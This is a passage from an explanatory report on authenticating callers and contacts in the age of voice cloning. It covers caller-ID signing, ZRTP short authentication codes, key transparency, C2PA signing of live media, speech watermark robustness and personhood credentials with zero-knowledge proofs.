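RFC 9795, a technical standard for the internet that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in July 2025, lets the token carry "rich call data", such as the caller's name, a logo and a reason for the call. The patient's phone could then show the clinic's name and "appointment reminder" instead of just a number. The token can also include a hash, a short fingerprint of a logo or other file, so that nobody can swap the file unnoticed.

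The stated reason for a call is weaker evidence than the caller's name, because no carrier can know in advance what the caller will say. A fraudster could sign a call with the reason "fraud alert" and then ask for a password.

### Checking who answers

The ordinary token authenticates only the caller. RFC 9970, the June 2026 standard by Peterson and Wendt, does the same for the party who answers. This matters because attackers can sometimes redirect calls, for instance to collect information from people trying to reach their bank.

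The answering side sends back a token with the same fields, but its signature authenticates "dest", the number reached, instead of "orig". If someone has forwarded the call, the reply must include signed records of the forwarding so that the caller's phone can tell a legitimate diversion from a hijack. Without those records, the answering side must not send the token. The standard suggests that callers could set their phones to abandon a call to a bank, for example, if the bank's number isn't authenticated. A phone could also check the destination before the call starts.

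The protection has limits. The person who answers can transfer the call to someone else, and the caller's phone can't always detect this. The standard covers only calls between two parties and does not address an attacker who replaces the audio. It also can't protect someone who dials a number supplied by a fraudster, because the fraudster's phone can prove that it has that number.

### Tying the number to its user

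The VESPER draft aims to show who is behind a number, as well as which carrier vouches for it. An earlier version, *VESPER* (Wendt and Sliwa, 2025), describes the process. The company that assigns a number gives the user a signed token proving the right to use it. Another organisation can vet the user's name or other details and issue a second token. The user presents both tokens to a certificate issuer and receives a delegate certificate, which goes into a public log. The user can then sign its own calls.

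The log lets others look for suspicious certificates, such as two companies claiming the same name. It can store hashes of private details instead of the details themselves. *VESPER* (Wendt and Śliwa, 2026) also links the number to a web domain, so a clinic's calls could be tied to its website. The August 2026 version is still an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. VESPER is designed to work alongside SHAKEN.

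The Verifiable Voice Protocol, another draft, relies less on carriers. The caller signs a token with its own key and links it to a file of credentials, which might show a company's legal identity, its right to the number and its permission for a call centre to ring people on its behalf. That permission comes close to the seventh claim, authorisation, but would cover only making the calls. The recipient would also have to trust the issuers of all these credentials.

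### Challenging the number instead

A different approach needs no carrier certificates. When a call comes in, the recipient's phone sends a short random code to the displayed number. If the caller has that number, the caller's phone receives the code and repeats it over the original call. A spoofer doesn't receive the code and would have to guess it, with a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code on a single try.

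This method can work over the old links that remove STIR/SHAKEN tokens because the code can travel as ordinary phone signals or tones. But both phones need compatible software, and exchanging the code delays the call. A clinic that calls from another line but displays its switchboard number would fail unless the switchboard could respond to the test on that line's behalf. The test proves only that the caller can receive calls at the number, so a criminal who has carried out a SIM swap would pass.

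### The finance officer and the clinic

Suppose the employee in the finance officer case gets a phone call instead of a video invitation. If the fraudster displays the real officer's number, an honest carrier should not give the call an A. But the bankers' figures show how often spoofed calls get an A or a B anyway, and a real call from the officer might arrive with no signature. The fraudster could also call from his own number and say he is at a hotel, and his carrier could correctly give that call an A. In each case, the employee could not tell from the signature or rating whether the voice is synthetic, or whether the officer is allowed to order the payment.

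In the clinic call, an AI agent might ring from a number belonging to the company that runs it. An A attestation would show the receptionist that the company has a right to the number, and rich call data might add the company's name. If the agent displays the patient's own number instead, a match with the clinic's records would be more useful, but a relative with the patient's phone could produce the same match. In both cases, neither the signature nor the AI-session identifier that some engineers have proposed adding to call signalling would show that the patient asked to move the appointment.

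Both the employee and the receptionist would do better to hang up and call a number they already have on file. Spoofing a number does not help an attacker receive that call. He would have to redirect it, take over the number or have the phone itself. RFC 9970 would make redirection harder. The person who answers would still have to confirm the payment or the new appointment.

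## Recognising a known contact by cryptographic key

A phone number can pass to someone else, but a secret key normally stays on the device that made it. Encrypted messaging apps can therefore give better evidence than caller ID that someone is the same contact as before. They can't show who that contact originally was, so someone who impersonated the US secretary of state on Signal in 2025 didn't need to break any encryption.

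### Keys and the man in the middle

Signal keeps a directory of its users' public keys. To write to Alice, Bob's app gets her public key from the directory and encrypts the message with it, so that only the matching secret key on her phone can decrypt it.

An attacker who controlled the directory could give Bob the attacker's key in place of Alice's. The attacker could then decrypt Bob's messages to Alice, read or change them, and re-encrypt them with Alice's real key before passing them on. Neither Alice nor Bob would notice this man-in-the-middle attack. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, considers it unlikely on Signal because it would take a privileged insider or someone who could get past the security of major cloud providers.

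Alice and Bob can rule out the attack by comparing keys. Signal gives each chat a "safety number", a long number that matches on both phones only if both have the right keys. If they meet, one can scan a QR code on the other's screen and the app compares the numbers. If they are apart, they have to send or read out the number over another channel, because an attacker in the middle of the chat could change a number sent in it.

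### A code short enough to read aloud

ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted internet calls, shortens the comparison to 16 bits, which a phone can display as two words. Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas (2011), in *RFC 6189*, describe how two phones agree on a key when they have never been in contact. In simplified form, with a public prime number *p* and a public number *g*, a call that Bob's phone initiates goes like this:

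1. Bob's phone picks a random secret *b* and computes *B* = *g*ᵇ mod *p*. It sends only a hash of *B*, which commits it to that value without revealing it.
2. Alice's phone picks a random secret *a* and sends *A* = *g*ᵃ mod *p*.
3. Bob's phone now sends *B*. Alice's phone checks it against the hash and ends the exchange if they don't match.
4. Alice's phone computes *B*ᵃ mod *p* and Bob's computes *A*ᵇ mod *p*. Both results equal *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*, which an eavesdropper who has seen *A* and *B* cannot feasibly work out. From this number each phone derives the encryption key and the 16-bit code.
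5. Alice and Bob read their codes to each other.

A man in the middle must run separate exchanges with Alice and Bob, which leaves him with two different secrets and two unrelated codes. The codes have a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of matching on each attempt.

Without the commitment in step 1, the attacker would be far more likely to succeed. He could collect *A* and *B* first, then try his own values until the two codes matched. With 256 trial values for each side, he would have 65,536 pairs and about a 63% chance that at least one matched. A computer could do this almost instantly. Although only one side makes the commitment, it forces him to fix his values for both exchanges before he has seen either *A* or *B*, so he gets only one guess.

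ZRTP phones also keep a secret from each call and mix it into the next one. After one successful comparison, Alice and Bob don't need to read out codes again unless a phone warns them that the stored secrets differ. An attacker who was in the middle of the first call has to stay in the middle of every later one, because if he misses one, he won't have the secret that is mixed into the next.

### When the voice can be copied

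The code rules out an attacker between the two phones, but not an impostor at the other end. If a fraudster uses his own phone to call Bob in Alice's cloned voice, both phones display the same code and the fraudster reads it out correctly, so Bob can judge only by the voice whether the caller is Alice.

A man in the middle could also use a cloned voice to replace the code Alice reads out with the one on Bob's screen. Zimmermann and his co-authors doubted this would work, because the attacker could not know when or how the two would bring up the code, and on video he would also have to match the lips. They argued that Alice and Bob need not know each other's voices either, as long as they would notice if the voice reading the code differed from the voice in the rest of the call.

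Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested these assumptions. They forged spoken codes either by rearranging words from recordings of the victim or by "morphing" another speaker's voice into the victim's after training on less than three minutes of speech. Thirty people listened to three recordings of a speaker, then judged whether other clips came from the same person. In a separate test, only two participants noticed that the lips in a video did not match a substituted code.

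The same researchers then ran a more realistic study with 128 people, who made internet calls from a browser and had to check both the voice and the code. Shirvanian and Saxena (2015), in *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, compared codes of two words and four words. The table shows how often participants accepted what they heard in the two studies:

| What participants heard | 2014 | 2015, two words | 2015, four words |
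|---|---|---|---|
| Real speaker, right code | 55% | 78% | 75% |
| Someone else's voice | 18% | 40% | 38% |
| Morphed voice | 51% | 44% | 39% |
| Rearranged recordings | 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Real speaker, every word of the code wrong | not tested | 26% | 32% |

In theory, a four-word code is 65,536 times as hard to match by luck as a two-word code, but people made more mistakes with it. When only one of the four words was wrong, they accepted the code 52% of the time. That figure matters less for ZRTP, because an attacker with a single guess almost always gets every word wrong. The 26% figure is more relevant. It means that an attacker who does not try to fake the voice has roughly a one in four chance of getting past a listener, rather than one in 65,536.

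Participants had heard the speakers only briefly and had nothing at stake, so people talking to a friend may do better. But the forgeries are more than ten years old. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about four times in five, and recognised AI-generated voices as such only about three times in five. The study did not test codes read aloud, but its results undermine any check that depends on recognising a voice.

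AI agents can't use the spoken check. Zimmermann and his co-authors call relying on a robot voice from the other end "worse than useless", since an attacker can easily forge one. ZRTP lets software digitally sign the code instead.

A bug in the app can allow wiretapping even when people compare their codes correctly. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) reports one such flaw, found by testing real ZRTP apps.

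### Few people compare keys

Most people don't compare keys in messaging apps. *Is that you, Alice?* reports a study in which 36 pairs of people used WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. After hearing about possible threats, 14% found and completed the key comparison. After the researchers also explained why the comparison mattered, 79% did, but it took them a long time, and it was unclear whether they understood what the comparison protected them from.

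Technical knowledge doesn't seem to help much. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues asked computer science students to deal with a man-in-the-middle attack on Signal. Only 25% completed the key comparison successfully, according to Sequoia PGP's *Hey Signal! Great Encryption Needs Great Authentication* (2021).

Comparing codes is harder when the two people are apart. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, had 25 young, technically aware people compare codes in a laboratory. With two phones side by side, they made almost no errors. When the other person's code arrived through a different app on the same phone, they accepted 40% of wrong numeric codes, and about 60% of those with only one wrong digit. They accepted 13% of wrong image codes. The participants knew they were looking for attacks and had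 no other task, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

### Letting the apps check

Key transparency automates most of this work. The provider keeps a log of the keys it has assigned to each account, and can add entries but not alter old ones. Alice's app regularly checks that the log lists only her own keys under her number. Bob's app checks that the key it received for Alice is the one in the log. A false key would therefore either appear in the log, where Alice's app can find it, or fail the check by Bob's app.

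A dishonest provider might try to keep two logs and show them to different users. Outside auditors are there to prevent this. The log is a Merkle tree, which condenses all the entries into one short value that changes if any entry does. The auditors follow each addition and sign only one sequence of these values. They don't see users' phone numbers and can't tell whether a new key belongs to Alice, so her own app has to check that.

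The large encrypted messaging services now use such logs:

- **WhatsApp** launched its log in April 2023. Meta (2023), which owns WhatsApp, still advised people to compare codes by hand if the automatic check found a problem. The internet company Cloudflare has audited the log since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* (2026).
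- **Messenger** followed in November 2025, as Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced.
- **iMessage** also has automatic checks. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a design that can detect two conflicting logs even if an attacker has compromised both the key directory and the log service. The service also signs a promise to record each new key, so that contacts can verify a new device at once.
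- **Signal** launched automatic key verification on 11 August 2026. The app checks its owner's keys by itself, but the user has to open a contact's profile and tap a button to check theirs.

Signal's app requires recent signatures from three auditors: Signal itself, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a fully malicious server could still show people different logs for up to a week before the apps displayed warnings. Key transparency therefore detects a swapped key after the fact. This should deter a provider that wants to keep its reputation, but a payment fraud could be finished before the warning appears.

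The warning is also easy to dismiss. If Signal's app finds an unexpected key on its owner's account, it reports that automatic verification is "currently unavailable". Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* says the feature can also be unavailable because the phone's clock is wrong or a contact has changed number, and tells users to use safety numbers instead.

### New phones, stolen accounts and strangers

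If Alice loses her phone and registers again on a new one, she gets a new key. A criminal who takes over her number through a SIM swap and registers it on his own phone would also get a new key, and the log would correctly record it as belonging to her account. Bob can see that the safety number has changed, but this nearly always means that Alice has a new phone. To rule out a SIM swap, he has to ask her through another channel.

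A thief with Alice's unlocked phone would pass every check in the app, as would an AI agent that operates her account, because her key would not have changed.

First contact is harder still, because there is no earlier key to compare. In mid-June 2025 someone created a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and posed as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted another to suggest moving to Signal. The State Department believed the aim was to use AI-generated text and voice to gain access to information or accounts. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025)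 reports that one official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

Signal's encryption would have worked as intended. The account had a genuine key, and the impostor had the matching secret. Automatic verification did not exist yet, but if it had, a green tick beside the account would have been accurate and might have made the deception more convincing. A minister who already had Rubio as a verified contact could have noticed that the message came from a different account, but one who had never heard from him on Signal could judge only by the name and the voice.

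### Calling back, code words and second channels

Calling back on a saved number works against a cloned voice or a new Signal account, as it does against a spoofed number, because the impostor doesn't receive the call. Lee describes an earlier case in which people received calls in a voice like that of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Someone appeared to have obtained the contacts from her phone, but the calls did not come from her number, so calling her usual number should have exposed the impostor.

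A second channel helps for the same reason, provided the person checking chooses it. The text message inviting one of Rubio's supposed contacts to Signal added a second channel, but the impostor controlled both.

A family code word is a shared secret that needs no software. The person receiving the call should ask for it and never say it first. It protects against voice cloning because even a perfect copy of a daughter's voice doesn't include a word she has never said in public. But an impostor can replay a fixed word once he has heard it, or relay it if he tricks the daughter into telling him. The family should therefore replace the word after use. They should also agree on it in person, because anyone who takes over one of their accounts may find it in old text messages. Questions about shared memories, such as what the two had for dinner last night, have similar weaknesses. Sequoia PGP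 considers these questions good protection against impersonation and says many users already rely on them, but they can't reveal a man in the middle who passes on the real answers.

The evidence for these procedures is mostly anecdotal. The Arup employee's call to head office exposed that fraud, though too late to stop the payments. The experiments on keys and codes didn't test call-backs or code words, but they suggest that people often skip an optional check, and are much less likely to skip it if its purpose is explained. A company can make the call-back compulsory, so that it doesn't depend on an employee trusting his doubts about someone who looks and sounds like his boss.

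## Marking where live audio and video came from

A contact's key shows which account is sending, but not whether the sound and pictures were captured by a microphone and camera or generated by software. Determining that requires provenance, a checkable record of where media came from and how it was changed. Software can attach a signed record to the media or hide a watermark in the sound or picture. Broadcasters have begun to test signed live video, but no calling product appears to sign live calls under the main standard.

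### What a signed record contains

That standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location and a hash of the image. It then signs a list of these statements and stores the signed record, which C2PA (2026) calls a manifest, in the image file. If an editing program later crops the picture, it can add a second manifest that records the crop and refers to the first. If someone changes the picture without adding a manifest, the hash no longer matches the image. Under C2PA's guidance for developers, each manifest must also record whether the software created the content or opened it for editing.

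The signature usually identifies a product, not a person. Since January 2024, the standard's default list of trusted signers has covered hardware and software. A separate extension is needed to name the person or organisation behind the content, according to Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a manifest "valid" if its signature and hashes pass verification, and "trusted" if its signer is also on the list. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

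Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the manifest, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so a missing manifest is not evidence of a fake. A valid manifest may not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for letting signers leave parts of a file out of the hash, since later changes to those parts would go unnoticed.

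### Signing a stream with no finished file

A camera can hash a photograph because it has the whole file. During a live stream there is no whole file yet, so version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, introduced a way to sign the stream in pieces. (The current version is 2.4.) Streaming services already cut video into segments, typically of one to ten seconds. The method that uses less bandwidth works like this:

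1. The sender's software creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in a signed manifest at the start of the stream.
2. It computes the hash *hᵢ* of segment number *i* and attaches a signature, *sᵢ* = Sign(temporary secret key, (*i*, *hᵢ*)).
3. The viewer's player checks the manifest once. For each segment, it recomputes the hash, checks the signature and confirms that *i* follows the previous number.

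An altered segment fails the hash check, and a missing, repeated or reordered one breaks the numbering. *VSI/EMSG Validation*, the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's guide to checking software, lists a separate error for each numbering problem. But a gap looks the same whether an attacker removed the segment or the network lost it.

Alternatively, the sender can put a full manifest in every segment, with each manifest identifying the previous one, as SVTA's *Manifest Box Validation* describes. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that temporary keys added 0.56% to the data sent, compared with about 5% for full manifests at low bit rates in earlier work.

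### Why calls are harder than broadcasts

C2PA (2026) presents its live feature as a tool for broadcasting and streaming. The feature covers only video packaged in a certain way, which WebRTC, a technology behind many internet calls, does not use. IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026) describes a workaround that puts the signatures inside the compressed video. Its demonstration sends a stream one way, through a server to a viewer, and is not a calling product. Vbrick's *Content Credentials* describes automatic signing of workplace recordings and edited videos, which doesn't help someone who has to decide during a meeting whether a participant is human.

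Timing is one obstacle. The sender can't sign a segment until it is complete, so the other person's app must either wait for the signature or play the segment unchecked. Even a one-second wait would be awkward in conversation.

Signing shorter segments also takes more bandwidth. Suppose an app sends sound in packets of 20 milliseconds and adds a 64-byte signature to each. The signatures take up 50 × 64 × 8 = 25,600 bits a second, about as much as the compressed speech. Signing one hash for each second of sound adds only 512 bits a second, but losing a single packet then makes the whole second impossible to verify. If the network loses 1% of packets at random, about 40% of the seconds would fail verification (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The app could send a separate hash for each packet so that the remaining ones could still be checked, but the extra hashes would take up some of the bandwidth saved.

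Call services change media in transit. A server may re-encode video for a slow connection or mix several voices into one stream. The result can look or sound the same, but its hash is different, so the sender's signature no longer verifies.

The server can check the original and then sign its own version with a reference to the sender's manifest. Norsk, a media server, offers this for live streams. If it has no verified original for a segment, it signs the segment without the reference and alerts the operator. With this approach, the recipient has to trust the server as well as the sender. The server can't do this in an end-to-end encrypted call because it can't read the original.

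Signing segments doesn't stop someone from relaying them. A fraudster in a genuine signed call with a finance chief could forward the stream into another meeting, where every signature would still pass. A calling app could guard against this by having the sender's device also sign the recipient's identity and a fresh random number, but a broadcaster can't do that for each of thousands of viewers.

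### Watermarks and compression

Because a watermark is part of the sound or picture, it can survive steps that strip a manifest. According to C2PA's deployment guidance, watermarks can withstand screenshots and re-recording, but they hold little data and attackers can sometimes remove or forge them. If a manifest is lost, a watermark can also point to a stored copy.

Designers of speech watermarks often train two neural networks together. A generator makes changes to a recording that people should not notice, and a detector scores recordings for the mark. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained such a pair to minimise:

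*L* = E[(1 − *D*(*C*(*x*)))² + *D*(*C*(*x*′))²]

Here *x* is the original recording, *x*′ is the marked version, *C* is the compression applied to both, and *D* is the detector's score. E is the average over many recordings. The loss is lowest when the detector gives every original a score of 1 and every marked copy a score of 0, even after compression. Other training terms penalise changes to the sound.

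Juvela compared the result with two existing watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark. The table gives the share of marked recordings that each detector found, at a threshold that also flags 1% of unmarked ones:

| What happened to the recording | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Opus, 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Sound above 4 kHz removed | 100% | 100% | 69% |
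| Room echo added | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 63% | 1% | 98% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbit/s | 1% | 0% | 84% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbit/s | 1% | 0% | 77% |
| Two neural codecs in a row | 7% | 1% | 51% |

The two established marks came through intact when tested with Opus, a common format for internet calls, and with a traditional phone line, which removes most sound above about 4 kHz. But their detectors did no better than chance after the speech had passed through Mimi or NanoCodec, which are neural codecs that rebuild speech from a short code. Juvela's version did much better, partly because its training included Mimi and another neural codec.

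Repeated processing damages audio watermarks more than a single pass does. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) passed speech from Moshi, a voice model, through the Opus codec eight times at 24 kbit/s. AudioSeal's detection rate was then 76.3%, compared with 90.7% for a new watermark, Redwing. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), four passes through EnCodec reduced AudioSeal's detection rate to 11.2%, while a newer method's rate was still 89.3%. Newer watermarks survive processing better, but an attacker can look for a codec that their designers did not train them against.

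Recovering the message in a mark is harder than detecting the mark. *CallShield* (2026) embedded 16 bits in speech and recovered most individual bits after simulated phone distortion, but recovering all 16 was difficult. If each bit had an independent 98% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 72% of the time.

### Marking fakes or signing real media

Fraudsters can try to remove a watermark from synthetic speech. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues for marking real media instead, using a secret key in the hardware that captures it. A fraudster would then need to forge a signature, which is much harder than damaging a watermark. But honest callers would all need suitable devices, and until most people had them, unsigned calls would be common.

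*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to live phone calls. The caller's phone plays six tones at 20 kHz and above, and its microphone picks up their reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. Software combines these movements with the speech to make a watermark that changes from moment to moment. The recipient's phone checks that the speech and the movements match, which should expose a cloned voice playing from a loudspeaker. The system adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay and runs on ordinary phones, though both people need the app. Hao and colleagues tested it with 22 speakers and eight phones. A fraudster talking in his own voice would presumably pass, since the system checks for a live speaker but doesn't identify them.

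### Would universal marking settle the matter?

If every generator marked its output and every camera and microphone signed what it captured, it might seem that a recipient could simply look for the mark. The argument depends on five premises:

1. All generators and capture devices take part.
2. The marks and signatures survive the call.
3. Nobody can remove a mark or obtain a signature for a fake.
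4. All media is either captured or synthetic.
5. Knowing which it is tells the recipient whether to trust the caller.

It is unrealistic to expect everyone to mark their audio and video. Anyone can download an open voice-cloning model, run it privately and leave out the watermarking step. EU law requires AI output to be marked, but someone planning a fraud has little reason to comply. Keeping marks intact during a call is easier, at least for companies that control the whole call. They could choose codecs that preserve the marks, or sign the media again after each change.

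Watermark removal and forgery are harder to prevent. The neural codec results suggest that a fraudster could erase some watermarks before the call begins. A fraudster might also add a forged "synthetic" mark to a genuine recording to discredit it. Signatures have a different weakness. Signing software can't verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera, so it will sign a fake stream if an attacker feeds one in, as *Signing Right Away* (2025) warns. An attacker can easily attempt this with a virtual camera.

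*Signing Right Away* proposes using secure hardware to protect the whole path from the sensor to the signature. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) instead trained software to recognise virtual cameras from technical data about the session. Their method needs no new hardware, but attackers may learn to imitate the data.

Secure hardware still can't stop someone from pointing a real camera at a screen that shows a synthetic face. The camera's signature would be valid, and the manifest would correctly state that a camera had captured the picture, but a cryptographic check cannot "establish that the scene itself is true" (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). A depth sensor might reveal that the face is flat, though it would not expose a robot with a realistic face.

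The line between captured and synthetic media is also unclear when the caller is honest. Noise removal may rebuild a voice with a neural network. Live translation replaces the caller's voice with a synthetic one speaking another language. Background replacement changes much of the picture, so a signature made at the camera no longer matches. The app could sign the edited picture and record the edit. But the recipient would have to trust the app, because sending the original for comparison would reveal the room the caller wanted to hide.

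Such processing also complicates watermarking. Juvela's generator is a neural codec that can mark a real person's speech as readily as a cloned voice, so its mark shows only that the audio passed through that model. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report in *CRAW* that noise removal defeats existing watermarks, although this may be fixable. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026), a signature hidden in speech passed verification in at least 97.6% of clips after noise removal. It was also reliable after Opus compression at 96 kbit/s and above, but Juvela's tests used heavier compression, at 64 and 32 kbit/s.

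The main weakness of marking where audio and video came from is that the source doesn't show whether to trust the caller. A legitimate caller from a clinic may have a synthetic voice, and a worker in a scam compound can appear on a real camera. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) says that provenance establishes "origin rather than intent".

### The finance officer's camera

Suppose a company gives its executives laptops that sign video at the camera, and its meeting software preserves the signatures. An employee who receives a request for HK$200 million could then check that the video is coming live from the finance chief's laptop. If a fraudster fed prepared footage into the meeting, as the police believe happened in Hong Kong, the footage would fail this check. The company would have to make the check compulsory, because otherwise the fraudster could join as a guest and explain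 the missing signature by claiming to be on a borrowed computer.

A valid signature would not show who was sitting at the laptop or whether the camera was filming another screen. Even if the finance chief was there, the signature would not show that he was allowed to order the transfer or was telling the truth about its purpose.

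## Credentials that prove someone is a person

A personhood credential supports the claim "I am a human", which a camera's signature does not, and it works without examining the voice, face or text. The holder proves once to an issuer that she is a person. Her phone can then give a cryptographic proof of this to any service that requests it.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, made the best-known case for the idea. The 32 authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, academics and builders of identity systems, and they disagreed among themselves about who should issue the credentials. By their definition, a credential certifies that an issuer believes the holder to be a real person who has not received one from it before. They set two requirements:

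1. **Credential limits.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and checks at enrolment that she doesn't already have one. Credentials must also expire, or holders must re-authenticate from time to time, which limits the use of stolen or sold ones.
2. **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The holder appears to each service under a pseudonym that she uses only there. The issuer does not learn where she uses the credential, and services can't match their records of her, even if they and the issuer pool everything they have.

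### One person, many accounts

The first requirement addresses what computer scientists call the Sybil problem, in which one party poses as many people. Adler and colleagues give the example of a 2017 US government consultation on internet rules, which received nearly 18 million comments from bots. AI makes such attacks more convincing because each false account can now hold its own conversation.

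An online service receives only messages from its users, and one computer can send messages for a thousand accounts. The service could make each account solve a puzzle, but someone with a thousand times the computing power can solve a thousand puzzles. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), John Douceur proved that no system can rule out Sybil attacks, in which one party controls many accounts, without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The same paper cites a result that if people can discard a bad name and take a new one, everyone has to distrust newcomers. Names that are free but impossible to replace avoid this problem, and a personhood credential is meant to provide them.

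The limit does little against a single targeted fraud, because an impostor like the one in the finance officer case needs only one account. Adler and colleagues concede that someone could also hand his one verified dating account to an AI agent and have it run a romance scam, though if the site banned him, he couldn't open another.

### How the proof hides its holder

Suppose Ana wants a credential. Her phone picks a secret number *s*, which never leaves the phone, and uses two public numbers, *g* and *p*, to compute *C* = *g*ˢ mod *p*. With toy values *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *s* = 7, *C* is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. Anyone could find *s* by trial with numbers this small, but when *p* is hundreds of digits long, the search is far too slow. The issuer confirms that Ana is a person who has not enrolled before, then signs *C* without seeing *s*.

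Ana must later convince a service that she knows *s* without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof does this: it shows that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. A classic version, Schnorr's protocol, works as follows:

1. Ana's phone picks a random number *k* = 4 and sends *t* = 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. The phone returns *z* = *k* + *cs* = 4 + 21 = 25, reduced to 3. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 matters.)
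4. The service checks that 2ᶻ and *t* × *C*ᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. The first is 8. The second is 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves 8.

An impostor who doesn't know *s* can prepare a *t* that works for only one challenge, which he has to guess in advance. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same *t* could work out *s* from the difference between the answers. The impostor's chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and negligible with numbers of realistic size. The service learns nothing about *s*, because it could have produced an equally valid set of numbers on its own by choosing *c* and *z* first and calculating *t* from them.

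This simple proof still reveals *C*, which the service could look up in the issuer's records. With a personhood credential, the holder's phone therefore has to prove a longer statement: "I know a secret *s* and an issuer's signature on the *C* made from it, and *N* = H(*s*, name of this service)." H is a hash function. The service sees only *N* and the proof. The phone also ties the proof to a fresh random number from the service, so that the proof can't be reused. Adler and colleagues sketch another version, in which the issuer publishes a list of public keys and the holder proves that one of them is hers without showing which.

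*N* is Ana's pseudonym at that service, and cryptographers call it a nullifier. If she uses a dating app twice and a meeting service once, the records might look like this, with made-up hash values:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana's name, *C* = 13 |
| Dating app, first visit | *N* = 4f1a |
| Dating app, second visit | *N* = 4f1a |
| Meeting service | *N* = b83c |

The two visits to the dating app match because the phone hashed the same secret, *s*, with the same name, so the app can refuse Ana a second account or keep her out after a ban. The meeting service has a different name, so the hash there is unrelated. Even if all three organisations combined their records, they would need *s* to test whether 4f1a and b83c belong to the same person, or whether either belongs to Ana.

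This works only if the secret is random. If the phone used a nine-digit identity number instead, anyone could hash each of the billion possibilities with a service's name and look for a match. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a design that starts from existing online accounts, has the same weakness, so it divides the calculation among several servers so that none can run the search alone. A dishonest service might also ask for a pseudonym under another service's name. World, the company behind World ID, requires services to sign their requests for pseudonyms, which should prevent this.

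World ID now differs somewhat from the example. According to World, its earlier version made the pseudonym by hashing the holder's secret with a value for the app and the action. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that in version 4.0, from April 2026, each pseudonym works only once. A service that wants to recognise a returning user stores a session identifier, and the user proves that the identifier belongs to the same World ID.

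The cryptography hides only the use of the credential. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still track people through their browsers, and on a video call Ana's face may identify her.

### Who could issue them

An issuer needs some way to tell that an applicant is a person and has not enrolled before. Adler and colleagues describe three, which issuers can also combine:

| Basis | What limits each person to one | Main weakness |
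|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state's own limits on passports, tax numbers or identity cards | About 850 million people have no official identity document |
| Biometrics, such as iris scans | A comparison with everyone already enrolled | Errors multiply as enrolment grows, and the data are sensitive |
| Vouching | Existing members confirm that the applicant is real | Separate circles of friends may vouch for the same person |

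**Government documents** are the easiest starting point where most people have them. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, so a private issuer can check the signature and base a credential on the data. An ordinary digital ID does not meet the second requirement. Estonia's national card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online but reveals who signed.

The European Union's digital identity wallet, an app for official credentials, could carry something closer to a personhood credential. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that EU member states act as issuers, since they already have the sensitive information that people hesitate to give to a new body. A website would receive tokens without any personal information, and each person could use only a limited number per site in a given period. This would let the site limit how often people visit, but without a pseudonym for each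 person, it presumably could not recognise someone it had banned.

World ID is based on iris scans. Nearly everyone has an iris, but to catch duplicates, the system has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. If *f* is the chance that two different people match by mistake and *m* is the number enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With *f* at one in a billion, that chance is about 2% when 18 million people are enrolled and 63% when a billion are. A stricter match threshold lowers *f* but lets more duplicates through.

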